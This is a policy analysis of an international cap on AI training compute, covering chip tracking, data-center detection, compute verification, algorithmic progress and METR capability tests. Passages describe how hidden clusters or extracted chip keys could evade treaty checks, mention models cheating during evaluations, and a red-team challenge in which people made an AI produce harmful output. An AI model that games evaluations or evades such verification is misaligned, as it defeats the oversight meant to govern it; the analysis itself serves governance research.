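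Erben and colleagues found that the link between compute and capability had weakened as developers relied more on synthetic data and on models that reason at length before answering. They recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of capability over time. MIRI adopts their reasons for measuring compute but uses the measure for roughly the purpose they advise against. Regulators can raise a threshold for scrutiny as the field advances, and mistakes in setting it matter less because they can look more closely at each model, whereas a fixed cap has to stay below the amount of compute that would produce a dangerous model for as long as the cap is in force.

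Scher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models may weaken their proposed agreement, which assumes that large gains require large training runs. They argued in 2025 that the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that delay would make it less reliable. They also acknowledge that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, but think a superintelligence controlled by a single company would concentrate power far more.

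They reject waiting until the danger is clearer. A cap on training does not restrict existing models, so governments would also have to control the use of any that are dangerous. Uuk reports that the open letter of November 2026, whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that the newest models already have dangerous cyberattack abilities. If so, the MIRI draft's permission to keep using existing models is riskier now than when it was written.

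## Checking compliance with a compute ceiling

To enforce a cap on training compute, inspectors would have to know how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are computing. Governments can already find the largest data centers, and sales records show who bought most of the chips. The tools for checking what a chip computes are mostly prototypes.

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only ASML builds the lithography machines needed for advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make all the main processor dies, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. No such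 international register exists yet.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI Data Center*, estimates that 20.2 million H100-equivalents were sold through 2025. It traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who think further work would reduce the untraced number to about a million. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a scenario for an American-Chinese slowdown called Plan A, is more hopeful and estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The other 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

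The records can miss large numbers of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The research organization C4ADS (2026) identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy only about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. However, Chinese buyers were hiding these chips from the United States, and not necessarily from their own government. Under an agreement, China would have to declare them, and the hard cases would be chips that a government itself wanted to hide.

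Chips could also help verify their own location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 km away. The method locates whatever machine holds the key, so it fails if someone extracts the key from the chip. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software versions are easier to fool than hardware versions, which need more research. But it argues that a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips to supply a large data center.

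The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. In July 2026 its supporters expected it to go into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, from NBC News, reports that Nvidia has developed technology that could meet some of the requirements, while the industry's trade association calls such features "complex, costly, and unproven".

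### Finding the data centers

The largest AI data centers are too big to hide. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s and draws 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognize the substations, rows of backup generators and cooling fans. In its two case studies, the images contradicted some of the companies' announcements. Satellite images cannot show the chips inside the buildings, and the method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

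By March 2026, Epoch AI had located only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity for its public dataset. The figure is a poor guide to what intelligence agencies could find, because Epoch AI relied on public evidence and looked mainly for the biggest sites.

Data centers start to look like other buildings below about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a cluster of 10,000 fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have even one. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose satellite-image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all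 the smaller ones. The 10-megawatt line rests on this single test, which included only four data centers below it.

Electricity records can help inspectors find large data centers, because a data center draws roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 of them. A cluster of 100 H100s is hard to pick out because it uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. Utilities also own the records, so a foreign inspector can get them only with the utilities' cooperation or through espionage.

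More efficient chips will make clusters harder to detect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) put the improvement in computing per watt at a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a cluster equal to 10,000 H100s but built with chips three years newer would draw about 2.4 megawatts instead of 10, well below the size that Clymer's classifier could recognize.

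### How large a hidden cluster could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try, they think nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

An estimate from the Plan A team is at the top of that range. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports one member's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 100,000 of the H100-equivalents sold through 2025. The post's author puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the agreement at around 20%. These estimates rest more on judgment than on measurement, and the team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

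Whether a hidden cluster could exceed the cap depends on how high the cap is. The table uses MIRI's figure of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each H100.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Found if nobody hides it? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | very unlikely | 116 days | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | unlikely | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
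| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | almost certainly | 3 hours | 116 days |

Searching for hidden sites cannot enforce the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster too small to find could exceed it in less than two weeks. Searching would work much better for the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review. A stricter cap leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous but is much harder to check. The MIRI draft's best protection is its control of new chips. If that control held, a hidden cluster could not grow, and inspectors would mainly be searching for chips sold before the agreement.

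### Checking what the chips compute

Declared data centers also need close monitoring, because Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 minutes. The more chips exist, the smaller the share that inspectors can leave unaccounted for. To be sure that no more than 10,000 H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million are doing forbidden work, they would have to account for 99.95% of the total.

The most reliable method is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off, but this also stops every permitted use. Scher describes slowing the links between small groups of chips as a less drastic option. Running a finished model needs little communication between groups, while a large training run needs a lot. The restriction would become less effective if engineers got better at training over slow connections, as DeepSeek's did with the H800.

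More precise methods try to establish what each chip actually did. A MIRI working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes the following steps:

1. Devices called network taps record the data that passes between the machines.
2. The operator commits to the record in a form that it cannot change later.
3. The verifier picks parts of the record at random.
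4. Computers that both sides trust repeat those calculations and compare the results.

A verifier can catch large lies with relatively few random checks. If 1% of the recorded pieces are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that the taps capture everything and that repeating a calculation always reveals a false record.

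*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record a cluster's traffic even if neither side trusts the other's processors. The recording provides raw evidence of what the chips did, but verifiers would still need other methods to judge whether the work was legal. In August 2026 the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot of such a system on one rack of Nvidia H200s.

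Power meters offer a separate check, because the electricity used should match the declared work. But an unexplained 2% of Colossus 2's computing would equal about 22,000 H100s, enough to reach the cap in half a day. Chips could also keep logs of their own activity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such logs could give the most detail, but that the verifier would have to trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips might need replacing. They expect that cheaters could get around logs, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

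In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today, but they expect them to be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their forecast deserves some weight because they assumed difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many small sites.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

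Spies, interviews and whistleblowers can be used sooner than the new devices, within a year according to Scher and Thiergart. How well they work depends on how many people know about a covert project and how loyal those people are. If 200 people each had an independent 1% chance a year of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would report it in a given year would be 87%. With 20 people it would be only 18%, and a government would choose loyal people, which would lower the chance further.

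*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a precedent for permanent inspectors. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched what left the gate. The paper identifies recruitment as a problem for AI inspections, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It also finds that governments tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, and proposes that unusual computing activity trigger one automatically.

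Nuclear inspections also show the danger of checking only what a state declares. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the international system built around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, including in Iraq. The stronger systems that followed have had no known major failure. That record is encouraging but limited, because there were few known attempts to cheat and a successful one might still be unknown. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting AI data centers would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

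### What monitoring gives away

Inspectors also learn things that the agreement doesn't cover. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a rival needs to check compliance can also reveal where to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worse when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike. Missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian facilities, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

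*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI between these cases. A large training cluster is as visible as a factory, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the military. An inspector who checks how heavily the chips are used could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power or how a company organizes its research.

Daley mainly argues that secrecy and doubt reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban did. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI could speed up this cycle, because a system that is better at spotting forbidden training is also better at extracting secrets from the same data, including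 data collected years earlier.

He applies this to an agreement that would only require governments to declare large training runs and let others monitor them. Governments would need more certainty under a cap, since one that stops at the limit loses more if its rival cheats.

The history of nuclear inspections supports him only in part, because fear of spying slowed agreements without making them impossible. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. But the two governments later let each other measure explosions at their test sites, and Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

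Optimists reply that engineers can limit what inspectors learn. In the MIRI working paper's design, the verifier does not receive the confidential data itself. Harack and colleagues propose a data center, inspected by both sides, that would run the checks on secret material without revealing it. Daley wants a similar safeguard, which he calls "filterability", under which the inspected side should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He notes that researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done across a whole system while a hostile state is trying to defeat it.

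A compute cap should be easier to check discreetly than rules about a model's behavior, because inspectors need to verify only a single number. The difficulty is showing that this number includes every chip that contributed to a run. To rule out other chips, an operator has to provide evidence about all its other work, including the work it most wants to keep secret.

The Plan A post instead considers publishing almost all training code. Its author guesses that this would give outsiders 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, but would also let covert projects use 38% of the progress. The guesses for the most secretive option are 0% and 7%.

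### Signals and timing

Foreign stations could estimate a nuclear test's yield from its seismic waves, but AI training produces no comparable signal. Data centers are more like the battleships of the 1930s, which attachés could see but not weigh. A satellite image gives a rough idea of how much computing a site can do, but it doesn't show whether the site is training one large model, training many small ones or answering customers' questions.

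Rivals also have much less time to respond to a training run than they had to respond to a battleship under construction or an illegal nuclear test. The owner of a finished model can use it the same day and can copy it to other machines. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after that point "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors could approve runs in advance and watch them in progress at declared sites, but at a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, they would have 28 hours from the start of training to find the building and get inside.

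## How a compute ceiling would lose its effect, and how it could be revised

A cap on training compute would weaken even if every developer obeyed it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. Better missile guidance weakened the 150-kiloton limit in much the same way.

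### How fast the compute requirement falls

Most proposals assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models, which found that the compute needed halved roughly every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The study covered models released up to 2023 and left out improvements in post-training.

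If methods become g times as efficient every year, a run of fixed size will match a run R times as large with today's methods after t years:

t = ln R ÷ ln g

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will match today's 10²⁵ FLOP models after about 2.1 years and today's 10²⁶ FLOP models after about 4.2. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall a hundredfold over those 4.2 years, from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft lets anyone train with up to 10²² FLOP without permission.

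Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. It measures how capability rose with compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, then attributes the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods. The central estimate is sixfold a year, but the three Llama generations separately gave fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold.

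They also estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 for the leading models of recent years. Freezing compute at its present level would slow progress by a little under half. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would first make new models less capable, and they would then improve at the slower rate. At that rate, new models would take three and a half years to improve by 1.05 units, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on this scale.

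The highest of the new estimates comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The average of these lines, weighted by his judgment, showed the compute needed falling about sixtyfold a year, while the median showed sixteenfold. After considering other studies, he settled on twentyfold.

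| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models up to 2023 | about 3 | 1.8–5.3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 | 9 months | 18 months |

The 2026 figure is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its author, Anson Ho, also worked on the two earlier Epoch AI studies. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because companies seldom publish their training compute and tests stop being useful within a year or two. Some results are still close to the old figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold a year from the falling prices of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The forum post *The nature of LLM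 algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025.

MIRI's figure is the least stable. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rate for a single capability level ranges from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. A commenter pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on the tests, and Scher accepted this as a limitation. His comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

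Scher measured how quickly later models catch up with abilities that earlier models already have, often by learning from a stronger model's output. That is the right measure of how soon a model trained under a cap would match current models. It probably overstates how fast capped models would improve after that, because their developers would have no stronger model to copy.

### Whether better methods need larger runs

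A cap would last longer if better methods depended on growing compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. At small scale, the inventions they tested raised efficiency by a factor of less than 10, and they estimated that the rest contributed another factor of less than 10. An earlier study had found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

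They found that most of the missing gain came from the Transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The other large gain came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text, which also matters more in large runs. By their reconstruction, these two changes account for 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

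If this is right, much of what looked like new invention was developers applying two old inventions at growing scale. A developer held at 10²⁴ FLOP would already have most of the Transformer's benefit at that scale. Epoch AI calculates that the study's results amount to an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. If that rate also held at 10²⁴, a capped run would take 5.7 years to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run, instead of 4.2.

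But the study's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its conclusions about large runs depend on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. It also largely left out gains from better data and post-training. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The need for large runs would probably slow progress under a cap but not stop it.

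The MIRI draft would let researchers run as many experiments as they liked below 10²² FLOP, but would prevent them from checking whether an idea still worked above 10²⁴. This would hinder work most on ideas like the Transformer, whose value shows mainly in large runs.

### Longer reasoning, post-training and distillation

A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. A cap on training does not count the compute a model uses to answer. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 17 billion parameters that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 could in principle do in under four seconds. About 300 million such answers would use as much compute as one training run at the cap.

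Reasoning therefore needs a large data center if millions of people use it, but not if a small group wants to solve one difficult problem. Scher argues that this makes the cost of running a model mostly irrelevant to catastrophic risk, and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. His critic replied that the cost still matters for the hardest tasks a model can manage. Both could be right about different tasks, but a cap meant to prevent the most dangerous uses should assume that an attacker will pay what it costs to run the model.

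Developers can also improve a finished model with reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of compute. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is several times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training, so the draft would probably have blocked developers from doing it in a single run. But Scher thinks most of the models he studied used less than a tenth as much compute for post-training as for the main run. The draft's post-training limit is a tenth of its cap, so a new model trained at the cap could still have a typical amount of post-training.

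More post-training can also replace part of the main training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by doing more post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI predicted at the time that GPT-6 would probably need more compute again, so the saving may have been temporary.

Distilling a larger model into a smaller one needs the least new compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. DistilBERT was an early and simple model, so the saving may be smaller for a modern one. Distillation also requires a larger model that has already been trained. Under a cap, it would spread the abilities of existing models to models that need less compute, but would not by itself produce abilities far beyond those.

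### AI systems that do the research

Under a cap on new training, developers could still use existing models to help find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI development could make up for limits on hardware this way. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough, but evidence of useful help has since grown. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This measures only programming, which is one part of research, but it weakens an assumption the draft depends on.

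This would lead to runaway progress if doubling research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency, because each improvement would then make the next one come faster. If efficiency less than doubled, progress would slow down. Epoch AI reports published estimates on both sides of that threshold.

Limited compute could also hold back automated researchers, since they would need large runs to test ideas that only work at scale. Another constraint is organization. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress, because it is hard to divide their work and combine the results. Neither constraint would stop them from improving data or small models, which would still be legal under a low cap.

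### Freezing the methods

To keep the cap effective, the MIRI draft would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. A technical body would classify such work as controlled, meaning researchers could continue it under monitoring, or prohibited. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

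The drafters think this is possible because few people do the critical work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The drafters accept that a few people with ordinary computers could still escape notice, and a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a data center.

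The draft's list of approved techniques for monitored runs limits the damage if some banned research continues, because MIRI expects the list to contain only methods that existed before the agreement. A secret new method could therefore be used only in runs below 10²² FLOP or at hidden sites. It would have to be a hundred times as efficient as the approved methods for a run of 10²² FLOP to match one of 10²⁴. Efficiency would take 4.2 years to improve that much if it tripled each year, but only two years if it rose tenfold each year.

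Progress can also come in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, earlier research found that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. Governments would have time to respond to a gradual decline, but a jump of that size might come without warning. A method unrelated to present AI could need so little compute that no cap would restrain it.

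### Lowering the cap

The naval escalator clauses let governments raise a limit when a rival threatened to build past it, as three governments did in 1938. The parties to a cap on training compute would instead have to keep lowering it to preserve its effect, because a fixed cap allows more capable models every year.

The limit on undeclared chips would have to fall too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that as AI needs less compute, inspectors have to monitor more of the world's chips. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to one in about two and a half years.

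The draft has a fast procedure for lowering these limits. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the limit on undeclared chips or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto.

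This would work well against a sudden discovery. It is less suited to steady progress, because both governments would have to agree to every lasting cut. If progress were threefold a year, they would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually, and if it were tenfold, by nine-tenths. Each cut would ban projects that had been legal the year before, giving developers in both countries a reason to lobby against it. The drafters present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, but it also lets the government less concerned about a loose cap decide how loose it becomes.

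The council must also hold a review conference every three years. In that time, methods would become 27 times as efficient at the threefold rate and 1,000 times as efficient at the tenfold rate. The drafters say the interval may need to be shorter.

The treaty could instead set a schedule that lowered the cap automatically unless the parties agreed to stop it. The rate would be hard to choose. If the parties planned for threefold progress a year and the true rate was tenfold, the cap would be 37 times too high after three years. If the research ban worked, the same schedule would cut the cap for no reason. The draft lets the technical body test models trained with permission, which would show how much capability a given amount of compute was producing. Those tests would be a better basis for each cut than a rate fixed in advance.

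The EU can change its threshold more easily because it needs no treaty partner's consent. Article 51 of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, and either body can extend that period by three months.

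The Commission could reasonably raise this trigger threshold, so that it still covers only the most advanced models, or lower it, because smaller training runs now produce the same abilities. A cap, by contrast, would have to be lowered to compensate for better methods.

### When to raise a limit or end it

Governments would still want to know how an agreement might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines when the parties should raise a compute limit, assuming that the NATO countries and China have signed and some other states have not. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none stated what would have to be achieved before its limits could end. Instead, they mainly set out how a dissatisfied party could leave.

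The paper grades possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave each government, and whether they have worked before. It ranks accuracy as the most important.

| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | medium | high | low | medium |
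| Fixed end date | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No serious AI incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A joint global AI project exists | medium | high | low | low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| Parties write the condition later | not rated | not rated | high | medium |

Progress in safety would be the most accurate basis for raising the limit, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test, its parties would have raised the limit too early.

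Finke therefore recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not accept the organization's proposal by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to end the limit would only have to keep refusing to agree until the agreement expired. The MIRI draft has no end date, so continued disagreement would leave the limit in place.

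Finke objects to fixed end dates on the grounds that developers would spend the final years preparing for expiry. The naval powers did something similar, starting seven battleships in the first year after their limits lapsed. With AI, better training methods would add to the surge after expiry. If research kept making training three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, even if the limit had not been raised.

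The two proposals also differ on how much notice a departing state must give. Finke suggests four months, based on a case in which a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to match the leading signatories and is starting to build a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once could resume training before the outsider caught up. About a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

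Under the MIRI draft, withdrawal takes twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still use force against it later if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A government could therefore leave the agreement but could not resume large-scale training, and many governments might refuse to sign for that reason.

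Finke's shorter notice protects a signatory that fears an outsider but gives little protection to the signatories that remain. A departing state would probably already have large data centers. With one the size of Colossus 2, it could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run about eleven days after its notice expired.

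## Ceilings on what an AI system can do

A treaty that limited capability directly would not need to lower its limit every year as training methods improved. A ban on models that can do a month of expert work unaided, for example, would apply whether a model was trained with 10²³ or 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also cover abilities that come from post-training or long reasoning, and it would allow large training runs that produce nothing dangerous. MIRI's researchers would prefer such a limit, and they chose to limit compute only because they expect test results to come too late.

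A capability ceiling requires a way to measure capability. Testers already try to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, how much it helps people with dangerous biology, and how much it speeds up AI research. Their method for measuring task length is the most developed.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted in human working time. For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

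P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the model's chance of finishing a task that takes a person t hours, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of finishing a ten-hour task.

A model can still be reliable on some tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A model whose horizon is below a treaty limit might therefore succeed every time at a particular dangerous task that is longer than the limit.

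The horizon also doesn't measure the quantity of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour work, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. A ceiling on the horizon would apply to each model, like the per-ship limit on battleships, so a developer could run as many copies of a legal model as its chips allowed.

### Current values and error range

In March 2026, after correcting a statistical mistake, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, growing about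 tenfold a year.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a treaty limit of 24 hours, the model could have been anywhere from far below the limit to almost three times the limit. American seismologists in the 1980s measured Soviet explosions more precisely than this, even from other continents.

METR's interval was so wide because its task collection contained few long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. After making the March correction, METR (2026) explained that results also become more sensitive to the choice of analysis when models can do nearly all the tasks. A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, objects that METR's curve does not account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI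 are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work.

| Change in method | Effect on the measured horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting METR's statistical mistake | up to 20% lower, at 50% success |
| Allowing for differences in task difficulty | about 10 times lower, at 80% success |
| Using OpenAI's internal work instead of METR's kind of task | 33 times lower, at 80% success |
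| Using Google's internal work instead of METR's kind of task | 41 times lower, at 80% success |

By Naam's figures, Google's horizon on its own work is about nine minutes, while the estimate based on METR's chart would be about six hours. The gap doesn't make METR's figure wrong, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, while most office work is messier. But a treaty limit of "eight hours" would mean almost nothing unless the parties also agreed on the tasks, the success rate and the statistics, much as the naval powers had to define standard displacement.

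Equal multiples on this scale also represent unequal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks and found that nearly all tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are similarly difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

Saturated tests would matter less to a treaty than to a forecaster, since inspectors need accuracy only near the limit. But METR's older tasks could measure time horizons only up to 16 hours, and models already on sale have passed that, so the limit would have to be higher. Inspectors would then depend on METR's new, longer tasks, for which most of the human times are estimates. Timing people instead would be slow. If the horizon grows tenfold in the next year, to about 400 hours, one person would need ten working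 weeks for a single attempt at a task of that length.

The abilities that worry treaty drafters most may be the hardest to score. In one new task, METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use in research, and the staff judged none of the results good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and METR called its result "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. Choosing a promising research direction requires similar judgment. METR has only a few tasks that test this judgment, so it cannot predict how soon models will master them.

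### Results that come late and depend on the tester

Developers can partly predict a model's performance before training it by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs that relate compute to how well a model predicts text. MIRI points out that a prediction score has no meaning for safety until someone connects it to real abilities, and that the formulas assume unchanged methods and data. A developer could therefore exceed a capability ceiling by accident, whereas it can calculate a training run's FLOP in advance. Once the model is trained, a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and further training can add abilities after the test.

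Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. METR chooses and adjusts the software that gives a model its tools, checks whether the model had enough computation to finish, and looks for runs in which it cheated, all of which can change the score. A test can show that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the model needed better tools. METR tries to get the best performance it can, while a developer whose product faced a ban would prefer a low score.

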